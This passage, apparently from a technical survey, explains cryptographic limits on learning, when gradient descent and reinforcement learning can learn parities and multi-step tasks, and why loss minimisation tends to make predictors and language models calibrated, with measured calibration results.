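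This speed requires more data. According to Hiroka, Hsieh and Shirakawa's *Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States* (2026), a learner with unlimited time needs about s/(ε²δ) blocks, where ε is the permitted error in the probabilities and δ is the fraction of cases in which the error may be larger. For a 1,000-bit source with ε and δ both 0.1, that is about a million blocks. According to Goldberg and colleagues, the efficient algorithm needs about n²s/(ε⁶δ⁵) blocks of n bits, or 10^14 blocks in the same example with one-bit blocks. Both figures omit constants, and the larger also omits logarithmic factors.

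*A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2026) studies how closely an efficient algorithm can estimate the length of the shortest program that meets a given standard in agnostic learning. The answer depends on a new parameter ℓ, the "advice complexity of sampling", which concerns how much advice an efficient program needs to generate the data. NP is hard on average if and only if estimating the shortest program's length to within a factor of ℓ^(1 − o(1)), which is nearly ℓ, is hard on average. The paper also characterises the absence of one-way functions in terms of the same length.

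### Why machine learning works anyway

Goldberg and colleagues argue that these results are consistent with the success of machine learning, including language models that extrapolate sequences and image generators that learn distributions. The five abilities are guarantees for all small circuits or all efficient sources, including ones built to hide a key. No practical method comes with such a guarantee, and none is known to break standard cryptography. Practical methods succeed on natural data, which have regularities they can exploit.

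Some restricted classes have provable learners. One is the class of rules that give each input bit a weight and answer yes if the weighted sum is above a threshold. Each example gives a linear inequality on the unknown weights, and linear programming solves these inequalities in polynomial time. If the rule may also use products of up to d input bits, the same method works in time that grows roughly as n^d, where n is the number of input bits, which is practical for small d. In 2016 Carmosino, Impagliazzo, Kabanets and Kolokolova found a learner for a richer class, shallow circuits that can also compute parities. The learner can ask for the circuit's output on inputs it chooses, and its running time is only slightly more than polynomial.

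The boundary between learnable and unlearnable classes is not well understood. A threshold circuit is a simple kind of neural network in which each unit outputs 1 if its weighted input is large enough. For circuits with two layers, no known learner does much better than going through all 2^n inputs, but nobody has proved that none can. Finding a learner that does would settle an open question about what these circuits cannot compute.

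The reply explains how both facts can hold, but it doesn't identify the property of natural data that makes learning possible. It also allows for hard cases within natural data. For example, a web page might list a password's cryptographic hash followed by the password. The hash practically determines the password, but if the password is long and random, a model that has not seen it before cannot feasibly work it out. Such passages are rare, so they hardly affect a model's average loss. For the rest of the training data, the existence of a small circuit with low loss does not show that training will find one, and the cryptographic results do not show that training will fail.

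### How secure the assumptions are

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, since anyone who could solve NP problems quickly could invert every efficient function. But P ≠ NP could hold without one-way functions, as in Pessiland. The main evidence that they exist is that cryptographers have failed to break the leading candidates. Liu and Pass list factoring, discrete logarithms and lattice problems as the best known. A large quantum computer could break the first two, so much of the newer cryptography uses lattices. It relies mainly on the hardness of "learning with errors", the task of recovering a hidden list of numbers from many linear equations with small random errors.

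A long failure to find a fast algorithm is weaker evidence than it seemed that none exists. In October 2026 Alman and Vassilevska Williams, in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted two hypotheses that computer scientists had used for years as starting points for other hardness results. The hypotheses were that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n takes about n² steps, and that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n places takes about n³. The new algorithms lower the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a million numbers, the first improvement saves about 1% of the steps, ignoring constant factors.

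The existence of one-way functions is a more robust assumption because it doesn't depend on an exact exponent. It requires only that no polynomial-time algorithm can invert the function. Even the 3-SAT algorithm of October 2026 takes more than polynomial time. A 3-SAT formula can express the search for a cipher's key, but it needs thousands of variables. With logarithms to base 2, the factor log log n/√log n in the algorithm's exponent equals 1 at 65,536 variables, so the algorithm saves nothing at that size.

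Another recent result slightly strengthens the case that lattice problems are hard. OpenAI has proved that it is NP-hard to find a lattice point whose distance from a given target is within a factor of n^(1/400) of the minimum, where n is the dimension. In 1,000 dimensions that factor is about 1.017. Lattice cryptography needs problems that remain hard with much larger factors and on typical instances, so the result does not show that it is secure. None of these results provides a way to invert a candidate one-way function or solve learning with errors.

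The case for unlearnable programs does not depend on any particular candidate one-way function. Levin constructed a function that is one-way if any function is. It splits its input into a very short program and some data, then outputs what the program produces from the data. If a one-way function exists, the short program is the code for it often enough to make the whole function hard to invert. Chakraborty and colleagues derive the existence of one-way functions from two assumptions. The first is that some NP problems are hard in the worst case, even for circuits that need to work only at infinitely many input lengths. The second is that every NP statement has a certain kind of zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier while revealing little else, and whose combined error rates are noticeably below 1. Hiroka and colleagues show that universal prediction is infeasible for sources that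 produce quantum states if "one-way puzzles" exist, a more general assumption than the existence of one-way functions.

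## What gradient descent can and cannot learn

The cryptographic limits on learning apply to every efficient learner. Developers train neural networks with gradient descent, which could be much weaker than the best efficient learner. Whether gradient descent learns a given function depends on whether a network of reasonable size can represent the function, whether the examples determine it, and whether training finds it.

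Representation and sample size are rarely the obstacle. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) recalls that a network of size about T² can represent any function that a program computes in T steps, and that the number of examples needed grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Training is the difficult part. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) notes that finding the weights that best fit a set of examples is NP-hard even for a network with two hidden units, and even if such a network produced the labels. This is a worst-case result, so it does not determine what gradient descent does on a particular problem.

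### Starting weights that contain a learning algorithm

In its simplest form, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes one labelled example at a time and changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on that example. Abbe and Sandon prove that this procedure is universal: if some efficient algorithm learns a class of functions from examples with accuracy α, then SGD can train some polynomial-size network, from particular starting weights, to an accuracy of α minus an amount that shrinks to zero as the inputs get longer. The starting weights do not depend on which function in the class is the target, and a program can compute them in polynomial time.

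In the proof, training the network amounts to running the chosen algorithm. One part of the network does the algorithm's calculations, and its weights must never change. So each unit's output is constant whenever its total input is above 1.5 or below −1.5. The slope is zero in those ranges, so a gradient step doesn't change the weights leading into the unit. These units can still do logic, with 2 representing "true" and −2 representing "false". An AND unit, for example, adds its two inputs and subtracts 2, which gives 2 if both are true and −2 or −6 otherwise.

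Another part of the network serves as the algorithm's memory and stores each bit in the sign of one weight. Control units determine which of these weights the gradient can reach. If the network's output is wrong, the gradient step multiplies each reachable weight by −1, which flips the stored bit.

If the output is right, however, the loss is at its minimum, the gradient is zero and nothing can be stored. Abbe and Sandon solve this by having the network pick a random label and output the opposite one. Whenever the random label is correct, the output is wrong, and the network stores the example with its correct label. About half the examples are lost because the output is right. After a set number of examples, the network switches to answering from memory.

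This is an existence result about starting weights. Constructing them is feasible, but only for someone who already has a learning algorithm to build in, and the result implies nothing about the random starting weights that developers normally use. For any constant c, Abbe and Sandon can build in a "metaalgorithm" that learns whatever some algorithm can learn within a limit of n^c on the number of examples and the time per example, much as universal search covers all programs at once. They see no obvious practical reason to train a network this way. But the theorem shows that proving SGD weaker than other efficient learners requires further assumptions, for example about the starting weights, the noise or the number of examples in each step.

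### A target with almost no gradient

Parity is the standard example of a function that gradient descent fails to learn. A hidden subset S of the n input bits determines the label, which is "odd" or "even" according to the number of 1s in S. For n = 50 there are 2^50 possible subsets, or about 10^15.

A circuit with at most 49 two-input gates computes any of these functions. As with the 128-bit key, slightly more random examples than there are unknown bits, here about 60, almost always determine which one is the target. Each example is a linear equation about which bits belong to S, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Gaussian elimination, the school method for simultaneous equations, solves such a system in about n³ steps, or 125,000. (It needs labels without errors. With even a low rate of random errors, the problem is believed to be hard for every algorithm.)

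Gradient descent has trouble because different parities are uncorrelated. If we write each bit as +1 for 0 and −1 for 1, the label is the product of the bits in S, χ_S(x). For another subset T, the bits that S and T share cancel in χ_S(x)χ_T(x) because their squares are 1, leaving the product of the bits that belong to only one of the two subsets. Flipping any of those bits changes the sign, so the average over all inputs is zero. A learner's candidate that contains 24 of the 25 members of S therefore predicts the label correctly on exactly half of all inputs, no better than chance.

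Now let f(x) be the output of a network, and let g(x) be the rate at which this output changes with one of the weights. For the squared loss ½(f − χ_S)², the expected gradient for that weight is

E[f × g] − E[χ_S × g].

Only the second term depends on the target, and it is the correlation between g and one of 2^50 mutually orthogonal functions. As in Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of all these correlations add up to E[g²]. If |g| is never larger than 1, the mean squared correlation over all targets is at most 2^(−50), so a typical correlation is at most 2^(−25), or 3 × 10^(−8). Rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic are about as large for numbers near 1. A learner would need about 2^50 random examples to estimate so small a quantity by averaging. The argument holds for any architecture and any weights, so at every point in training the expected gradient is nearly the same for almost all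 targets.

*Provable limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2018), an earlier version of their paper, illustrates the failure with images. Each image was a 13 × 13 grid in which every square was black with probability 1/2, and the label was the parity of the number of black squares. Abbe and Sandon trained a network with three hidden layers of 128 units on 1,000 images, several times as many as Gaussian elimination would need. The network learned the training images but did no better than chance on new ones.

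### Noise, batch size and precision

A tiny gradient does not by itself prove that training fails. With exact arithmetic, someone could choose starting weights at which minute differences grow over time until they determine the result. Abbe and Sandon's impossibility theorem therefore assumes that a little random noise is added to the weights at every step.

The theorem uses a quantity called *cross-predictability*, which is the mean squared correlation between two functions drawn at random from the class. For parities of n bits it is 2^(−n). For products of k hidden bits, known as monomials of degree k, it is one divided by the number of ways to choose k bits out of n. The accuracy after training is at most

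½ + (J/σ) × (1/m + cross-predictability)^(1/4),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and m is the number of fresh examples in each step. J is the total size of the gradient steps that the network would take if the labels were coin flips. If the size of the network, the number of steps and the other settings are all polynomial in n, then J is polynomial too. Full-batch gradient descent, which averages over the whole distribution so that 1/m disappears, then fails on any class whose cross-predictability shrinks faster than every polynomial. This holds for every choice of architecture and starting weights.

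This means noisy full-batch gradient descent learns monomials efficiently only if k stays constant as n grows. With 50 bits there are 19,600 products of three bits, few enough for a network to have a unit for each, but there are about 10^14 products of 25 bits.

The noise can be extremely small. For parities, Abbe and Sandon prove that noise with a variance of 2^(−n/10) keeps the accuracy below ½ + 2^(−n/10) for 2^(n/10) steps, if n is sufficiently large. That is about 10^30 steps for n = 1,000, but it would be only 32 for n = 50, so the theorem is informative only for much longer inputs.

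Batch size matters as much as noise. With m = 1, the formula no longer rules out success, because the gradient on a single example is not small and can depend strongly on the label. The information disappears only when many examples are averaged. Abbe and Sandon use single-example gradients in their construction. Their network for parities of 50 bits would store up to 50 examples in 2,550 weights, and SGD would train it on about 100 examples. The general construction also tolerates errors of up to 1/(n²t) in every weight at each of its t steps.

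In the 2021 paper, Abbe and colleagues show how the power of SGD depends on the batch size b and the precision ρ to which the gradient is rounded. If b × ρ is less than 1/8, SGD on a suitable network can imitate any algorithm that learns from examples. If b is much larger than log(n)/ρ², SGD can do no more than a statistical-query algorithm, which receives only approximate averages over the data, not individual examples. Michael Kearns proved in the 1990s that such algorithms cannot learn parities efficiently. For n = 50 and gradients rounded to the nearest thousandth, SGD can imitate any algorithm that learns from examples when batches have fewer than 125 examples, and is limited to statistical queries when they have far more than 4 million. The theorems do not cover the range in between.

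Full-batch gradient descent on a fixed set of m examples is also universal if ρ is below 1/(8m). For 1,000 examples, this requires 13 bits of precision. All these positive results depend on specially constructed networks.

### Sparse parities and hidden progress

Ordinary networks do learn parities when only a few bits matter. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on parities of k = 2, 3 or 4 hidden bits out of n = 10, 20 or 30. They used 15 network designs, including two-layer networks with 10 to 1,000 hidden units and single neurons with a wave-shaped activation function. They varied the batch size from 1 to 1,024, the type of random starting weights and the loss function. In every combination, at least one of four learning rates led to perfect accuracy on 8,192 test examples within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. Transformers,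 the type of network behind language models, also succeeded, but only with batches of at least 16.

The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k. This is close to the best that gradient methods can do, because statistical-query algorithms need on the order of n^k queries. However, the growth became steeper on larger problems. In most runs, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose abruptly to 100%.

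Barak and colleagues give several reasons to reject the idea that SGD wanders at random until it happens on the answer, even though a flat curve followed by a sudden jump suggests it. Over a million runs, none succeeded unusually early, whereas a random search is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any other. The time to success depended mostly on the starting weights and little on which examples came up. Widening the network stopped helping beyond a certain point, whereas it should speed up a random search in proportion to the width.

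The expected gradient contains a usable signal from the beginning. This can be seen in a single unit that starts with all its weights equal to 1 and outputs the weighted sum of its input bits if this is positive and 0 otherwise. Apart from its sign, the gradient for the weight on bit i is the average of χ_S(x) × x_i over the inputs x whose bits have a positive sum, multiplied by the probability of such an input. Multiplying χ_S(x) by x_i leaves a product of k − 1 bits if i belongs to S and k + 1 bits if it does not. A positive sum is more strongly correlated with products of fewer bits, so the gradient is larger for the bits that matter. For n = 51 and k = 4, it is about 0.0011 for the four relevant bits and 0.00007 for the other 47. A batch of a few million examples is enough to tell the two groups apart.

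Barak and colleagues prove that SGD learns the parity of k of the n input bits in a number of steps polynomial in n, if the network has two layers and a particular kind of random starting weights, and each batch has on the order of n^k examples. The theorem does not explain why much smaller batches worked in the experiments.

The whole course of training can be followed for a simplified network. The network divides the input into k groups, each containing one relevant bit, computes a weighted sum for each group, and multiplies the k sums. With the right loss function, each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights, while the expected gradient for the irrelevant weights is zero.

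Suppose that k = 4, each group has 100 bits and all weights start at 1. A relevant weight v then grows at the rate v³, slowly at first and then very quickly. Accuracy rises only from 50.002% to 51% in the first 96% of the training time, by the end of which v has reached 4.9, and then climbs to 100% in the remaining 4%. For most of training, accuracy barely reflects the growth of the relevant weights. Barak and colleagues found a similar hidden signal in ordinary networks by measuring the largest change in any weight since the start of training, which behaved differently when the labels were pure noise.

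### Staircases and leaps

A target with many relevant bits can still be easy if it also contains simpler terms. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare two functions of four hidden variables among d inputs, each of which is +1 or −1:

z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄  and  z₁z₂z₃z₄.

The first function is called a staircase. Its term z₁ produces a strong gradient, so the network soon learns to use z₁. The term z₁z₂ then adds only one unknown variable, so the network can find z₂ almost as easily. It learns z₃ and z₄ in the same way. The second function has no such intermediate terms, so the network has to find all four variables at once.

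The *leap* of a function measures this difference. It is the largest number of new variables that any term adds when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. The leap is 1 for the staircase, 4 for the single product, and 4 for z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆z₇, whose last term adds four variables.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that SGD on an ordinary network learns a function of leap L in about d^(L − 1) steps, or about d steps if L is 1. With 100 inputs, the staircase would take about 100 steps and the single product about a million, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The conjecture excludes a negligible set of functions and networks whose starting weights imitate another algorithm. They prove a version of it for two-layer networks, a restricted class of functions and normally distributed inputs. The proof also modifies SGD in several ways to make the analysis possible.

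In one experiment, a network with 100 inputs and 300 neurons was trained on a sum of four products. The products had 1, 5, 9 and 14 variables, and each included all the variables of the previous one. The error fell in four separate drops with long plateaus between them, and the plateaus were longer before larger leaps, where the next product added more new variables. The network thus learned the terms from simple to complex, as if following a curriculum, although nobody had put the examples in order.

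### Showing the intermediate steps

Training data can also supply the intermediate steps directly. Text that works through a problem step by step before answering is called a *chain of thought*. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) analyses a one-layer transformer that learns the parity of k hidden bits by combining them in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on.

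Suppose 16 of 50 bits are relevant. There are about 5 × 10^12 ways to choose 16 bits, so by the orthogonality argument a typical gradient signal for the final answer is at most about 4 × 10^(−7). But there are only 1,225 ways to choose a pair, and a label for one pair's product gives a signal of up to about 0.03. With labels for all 15 intermediate results, each step becomes easy to learn.

Kim and Suzuki prove that a single gradient step is then enough if the transformer receives the correct earlier results while it learns each later one. If it has to use its own earlier outputs, the number of steps grows only logarithmically, provided that training uses additional data to filter out uninformative intermediate outputs. Their transformer has a built-in function that multiplies two bits, so it only has to learn which bits to combine. Whoever writes the intermediate labels must already know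 the hidden subset, so these labels provide help that ordinary examples do not.

Demonstrations of this kind may be rare in real data. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) trained transformers on the parity of all 50 bits of an input. A fraction p of the training sequences listed the running products x₁, x₁x₂, x₁x₂x₃ and so on before the answer, and the rest gave only the answer.

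With p = 0.25, the models were still guessing after 12.8 million sequences when they always chose the most likely next symbol. But they had learned the long method. When their outputs were sampled at random instead, they used it a quarter of the time and were correct whenever they did. The rest of the time they gave a short answer, which was right half the time.

The threshold for success is p = 1/3. All long answers begin with x₁, and so do half of the short ones. Therefore, after writing x₁, a model that has learned the right frequencies continues with probability 2p/(1 + p) and stops with probability (1 − p)/(1 + p). Continuing is more likely than stopping only if p is above 1/3.

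Tsilivis and colleagues then switched to reinforcement learning, which trains the model on its own outputs and rewards correct ones. Accuracy rose to 100% almost at once. In the simplest version, the model trains only on its correct outputs. Long answers are always correct and short ones are correct only half the time, so each round doubles the odds of a long answer. Starting from 25%, one round raises the share of long answers to 40%, which is above the threshold. Starting from 1%, it takes six rounds to pass the threshold. For a simplified model, Tsilivis and colleagues prove that the two stages together learn parity in polynomial time unless the demonstrations are exponentially rare.

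The same recipe worked for multiplying two five-digit numbers, where accuracy rose from about zero to nearly 100%. It failed for seven-digit numbers when only 10% of the training sequences showed the working, because the models had not learned the long method in the first stage.

### Rewards for the final answer alone

Developers commonly train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, without labels for the steps. This can bring back the problem of the missing gradient. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) considers a tree of H reasoning steps and a learner that initially chooses each step at random. The learner needs at least on the order of 2^H/H attempts if it is rewarded only at the end, but about H log H are enough if it is rewarded for each correct step. For 30 steps, ignoring constants and other factors, that is 36 million attempts versus about 100.

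A language model does not start from random choices, and several 2026 results concern how good the starting model has to be. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) studies a model that already has all the skills it needs and must learn which to use at each step. The paper defines the *task-advantage ratio* of a skill at a given step as the probability of a correct final answer if the model uses the skill there, divided by the probability if it does not. Training makes the skill more likely at that step if the ratio is above 1 and less likely if below 1.

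If the correct skills have a clear advantage throughout, the model learns the whole sequence, and the number of training rounds this takes grows with the square of the sequence's length. Without such an advantage, training can take exponentially long or settle on a wrong method. Suppose a weak model takes the correct first step but usually gets the later ones wrong, and so succeeds 10% of the time, while a crude shortcut gives the right answer 50% of the time. The ratio of the correct step's success rate to the shortcut's is then 0.2, and training makes the model less likely to take the correct step.

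Easy problems can provide the missing signal. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander et al., 2026) analyses a one-layer transformer that receives two chains of n linked points in scrambled order. Given a starting point, the transformer has to name the end of that point's chain, and it may write down other points before answering. The reward depends only on the final answer.

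They assume the model begins with a slight preference for moving forward along the chain. If enough of the training problems start near the end of a chain, the model learns to follow chains step by step, in time that grows as n². It can then also follow chains from starting points farther from the end. If all the problems start at least a fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end, the model's behaviour hardly changes until the training time is exponential in n.

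An untrained model sometimes jumps to a random place, after which it is equally likely to end up on either chain. If it avoids a jump with probability 0.8 at each step, it completes 50 steps without jumping only about once in 70,000 attempts, so a slightly better choice at one step has almost no effect on the average reward.

Ran-Milo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, to solve systems of arithmetic equations. After training only on problems of difficulty 15, the model solved 52.9% of new problems of that difficulty. It solved 96.2% after training on a mixture of difficulties from 1 to 15, and 91.6% after training on a mixture from 1 to 10, which included no problems as hard as the test problems. Training on only very easy problems did not work either.

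### From parities to natural data

Natural data probably give gradient descent a stronger signal than parities do. Abbe and Sandon suggest that the functions people want networks to learn from images and sounds are correlated with each other and with simple features. For example, the objects in a picture are correlated with whether it was taken outdoors, which is correlated with whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A network with random weights is likely to have some correlation with the colour of that pixel, which gives training an initial signal. They present this as a belief and do not measure the cross-predictability of any natural data.

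Even high cross-predictability does not guarantee that a class of targets can be learned. For example, a target might be the constant "yes" with probability 10% and a completely random function otherwise. Two targets drawn this way are both constant 1% of the time, so the cross-predictability is at least 0.01 for inputs of any length, but no efficient method can learn the random functions that make up the other 90% of targets.

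The staircase results have a similar gap. They assume that the inputs are independent and that only a few of them, or a few combinations of them, matter. Neither assumption fits text, where each word depends on many others. A theory of learning from text would need a counterpart of the leap for such data. Barak and colleagues leave open to what extent tasks in language or programming contain subtasks that, like parity, can be solved only by finding several relevant features at once. Like the passages with hashed passwords, such subtasks could be too rare to affect a model's average loss much.

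The results on intermediate steps suggest that what a model learns depends partly on how often its training data include those steps. Tsilivis and colleagues assume that internet text contains correct, complete demonstrations of even very hard tasks, though perhaps few of them. If a task has no such demonstrations, and no easier versions that a partly trained model sometimes solves, their theorem gives no reason to expect training to find the solution, even if a small network could compute it.

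## When minimising loss makes a predictor calibrated

Gradient descent can fail to find a small network that would answer every question correctly. Calibration is a weaker requirement, and ordinary training can plausibly meet it. A predictor is calibrated if events it gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. It is multicalibrated if this also holds within every group that a stated class of tests can pick out, such as medical questions or questions in French. Kosoy and Appel's optimal estimators are approximately calibrated because they are nearly optimal by definition. A trained network is not guaranteed to be nearly optimal, so we need to know how close to optimal a predictor must be to be calibrated.

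### Turning a detectable error into a lower loss

Let f be the forecast for a question and y the outcome, which is 1 or 0. A test c takes the question and the forecast and returns a number between −1 and 1. For example, it might return 1 for medical questions and 0 for all others. The correlation between the test and the prediction error is

β = E[c × (y − f)].

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, define multicalibration as the requirement that β be close to zero for every test in the class. If β is not zero, we can replace f with f + βc. The expected squared loss becomes

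E[(y − f − βc)²] = E[(y − f)²] − 2β × E[c(y − f)] + β² × E[c²].

The middle term is −2β², and the last is at most β² because c² ≤ 1. The correction therefore lowers the loss by at least β². If a corrected forecast is below 0 or above 1, moving it to the nearer of those two values lowers the loss further.

With β = 0.1, the loss falls by at least 0.01. Suppose a quarter of all questions are medical and the forecasts for them are too low by 0.4 on average. Then β = 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1, and adding 0.1 to these forecasts lowers the loss by 0.0175. Adding the full 0.4 would lower it by 0.04. The lemma uses the smaller step because it has to work for every test.

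Since squared loss lies between 0 and 1, at most 100 such corrections are possible with β = 0.1. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* and used repeated corrections to prove that a fairly small multicalibrated predictor always exists. Suppose circuits of size s can pick out the groups, and each group contains at least a fraction γ of the population. Then some circuit with a size of order s/(α⁴γ) is calibrated to within α on every group. With α and γ both 0.1, that is 100,000 times s, ignoring constants. The size does not depend on how complicated the true probabilities are.

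### Networks with the lowest loss for their size

Ordinary training tries to minimise the loss over networks of a fixed size, without searching for failed tests. Błasiok and colleagues prove that, for most sizes, a network that minimised the loss would be multicalibrated.

The predictors are networks with n units, and the tests are networks with k units. If a predictor fails a test, a network with n + k + 2 units can compute the corrected forecast, using n units for the old forecast, k for the test and 2 to keep the result between 0 and 1. So a slightly larger network could do better, though one of the same size might not.

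Let R_n be the best loss for size n, and suppose that adding k + 2 units would lower R_n by at most α. If the predictor's loss is within ε of R_n, the correction can lower that loss by at most α + ε. The correction lowers the loss by at least β², so β is at most √(α + ε) for every test.

It remains to count the unlucky sizes, those at which k + 2 more units would lower the best loss by more than α. As in Eaton and colleagues' argument about agreement between networks, the best loss can fall by more than α at most 1/α times along the sizes n, n + (k + 2), n + 2(k + 2) and so on. There are k + 2 such sequences, so there are at most (k + 2)/α unlucky sizes. For tests with 98 units and α = 0.01, that is at most 10,000 sizes, or 1% of all sizes up to a million. At every other size, a network with the lowest possible loss has a β of at most 0.1 on every such test, even if its forecasts are far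 from the true probabilities.

Unlucky sizes do occur in similar settings. Błasiok and colleagues study predictors that may read only n of the input bits, when the label is the majority vote of all the bits. With 101 bits, a predictor that reads 100 or fewer misses at least one bit whose correlation with the prediction error is about 0.04. A slightly better predictor therefore always exists, but it has to read another bit. Choosing the size by minimising the loss plus a small penalty for each unit avoids unlucky sizes.

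### Finding the test that a predictor fails

The theorem assumes a network whose loss is close to the lowest possible for its size. Błasiok and colleagues point out that their result concerns what networks can represent and does not apply to specific training algorithms such as SGD.

One could instead take an imperfect network, look for a test that it fails, and correct it. Finding such a test is itself a learning problem. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (2025) describes *weak agnostic learning* as finding a hypothesis that is somewhat correlated with the labels whenever some member of a class is sufficiently correlated with them. Here the labels are the prediction errors. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that an efficient weak agnostic learner for a class of tests yields an efficient way to multicalibrate against that class, and vice versa. The number of examples needed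 grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests. But under cryptographic assumptions, the running time must in general grow at least as fast as some fixed power of the number of tests.

The pseudorandom function with a 128-bit key shows how large the gap can be. A network that always outputs 1/2 for the function's labels is calibrated, because half the labels are 1. The test that returns 1 when the function returns 1, and −1 otherwise, has a β of 0.5, and the correction makes every forecast exactly right. But no efficient learner can find this test without the key. A network can therefore do as well as any efficient training allows and still fail a test that a small network can compute.

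### Corrections that use only the forecast

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) give a weaker condition in a companion paper, *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* The condition is that no correction based only on the forecast, such as changing every forecast of 0.7 to 0.6, lowers the predictor's expected loss. For any strictly proper loss, including squared loss and log loss, a predictor meets this condition exactly when it is perfectly calibrated.

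Real predictors are at best approximately calibrated, so the paper also proves a quantitative version. Let the *post-processing gap* be the most that such a correction could lower the squared loss, if the size of the correction may not change faster than the forecast itself. Let the *smooth calibration error* be the largest β for any test that depends only on the forecast and is similarly smooth. Then

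(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × (smooth calibration error).

The first inequality is the lemma above, restricted to these tests. If the best correction would lower the loss by only 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. A similar theorem holds for log loss, with corrections applied to the log-odds.

For some kinds of model, minimising a loss does not guarantee this condition. Suppose that x is spread evenly between −3 and 1 when the outcome is 0, and between −1 and 3 when it is 1, with both outcomes equally likely. Logistic regression fits a smooth S-shaped curve to these data. At x = 0.9 the best curve gives outcome 1 a probability of about 0.79, although the true probability is 0.5 everywhere between −1 and 1. A simple correction would fix this, but logistic regression cannot produce the corrected curve.

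A deep network can include such a correction by adding a few layers. Błasiok and colleagues argue that if the correction would noticeably lower the loss, further training would probably have found it, or the developers would have added a layer and trained again. They prove a version of this for an idealised learner that minimises the loss plus a penalty of λ per unit of complexity. If a correction adds at most one unit, the learner's smooth calibration error is at most √λ. The claim that gradient descent behaves like this learner is a conjecture.

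The argument is more convincing for this condition than for multicalibration because the search is much easier. A correction to the forecast is a function of one variable, which anyone could estimate by grouping a few thousand examples into ten forecast ranges and comparing forecasts with outcomes in each. The tests for multicalibration may include every small network, and there is no feasible way to search them all.

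The relevant loss is the loss on new data. Błasiok and colleagues use this to explain the overconfidence of many image classifiers of the 2010s, which developers trained on small datasets until the models fitted the training images almost perfectly. Language models typically see most of their training text only once, so their training loss is close to their loss on new text.

### From next words to whole answers

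A language model gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), but the same answer can take many forms, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore sample a model's response to a question 50 times, group the responses by meaning, and take the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. This belief is read from the output distribution and may differ from any confidence the model states in words.

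Suppose this confidence is 70% on a set of questions but the most common answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its log loss by making that answer less likely, however it is worded. Because the model writes one token at a time, it would need to estimate before the first token how likely it is to end up giving that answer. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predict that a model will be calibrated when it has only been pretrained on text and can easily learn to predict its own distribution of answers from the question alone. They prove parts of this argument and leave others as conjectures.

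They tested it in more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the pretrained models, including the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and more accurate models were no better calibrated. Many models with further training were overconfident. In one family of Mistral models, training to imitate example answers, which still minimises log loss, left calibration mostly intact. Later training on preferences between answers, which does not use a proper loss, damaged it.

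Step-by-step reasoning also disturbed the calibration of pretrained models, as predicted, because a model usually cannot predict the result of a long calculation in advance. On school mathematics problems, these models were underconfident. The most common answer was almost always right but made up much less than 100% of the samples.

### Measured calibration of language models

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 contained an early and influential example of this pattern. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities for the options closely matched its accuracy, but reinforcement learning made the match much worse.

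In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separated the effect of later training from that of the chat format. They gave six open models questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and recorded the probability each model gave to each answer letter. They measured expected calibration error, which sorts answers into ten ranges of confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, so a perfectly calibrated model scores zero.

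| Model | Pretrained | After instruction tuning | Tuned, in chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Accuracy rose at each stage while calibration got worse. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the tuned models how likely a given answer was to be correct. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the prompt attributed the answer to the model than when it attributed the same answer to the user, depending on how they measured confidence.

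*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) compared several measures of confidence on 685,000 responses from up to 20 models. Many tuned models put nearly all their probability on one answer letter, whether or not it was right. Some models trained to reason at length, such as DeepSeek-R1, avoided this, but others, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, did not. When answers were long, agreement among ten samples tracked accuracy well, but stated confidence had little relation to accuracy.

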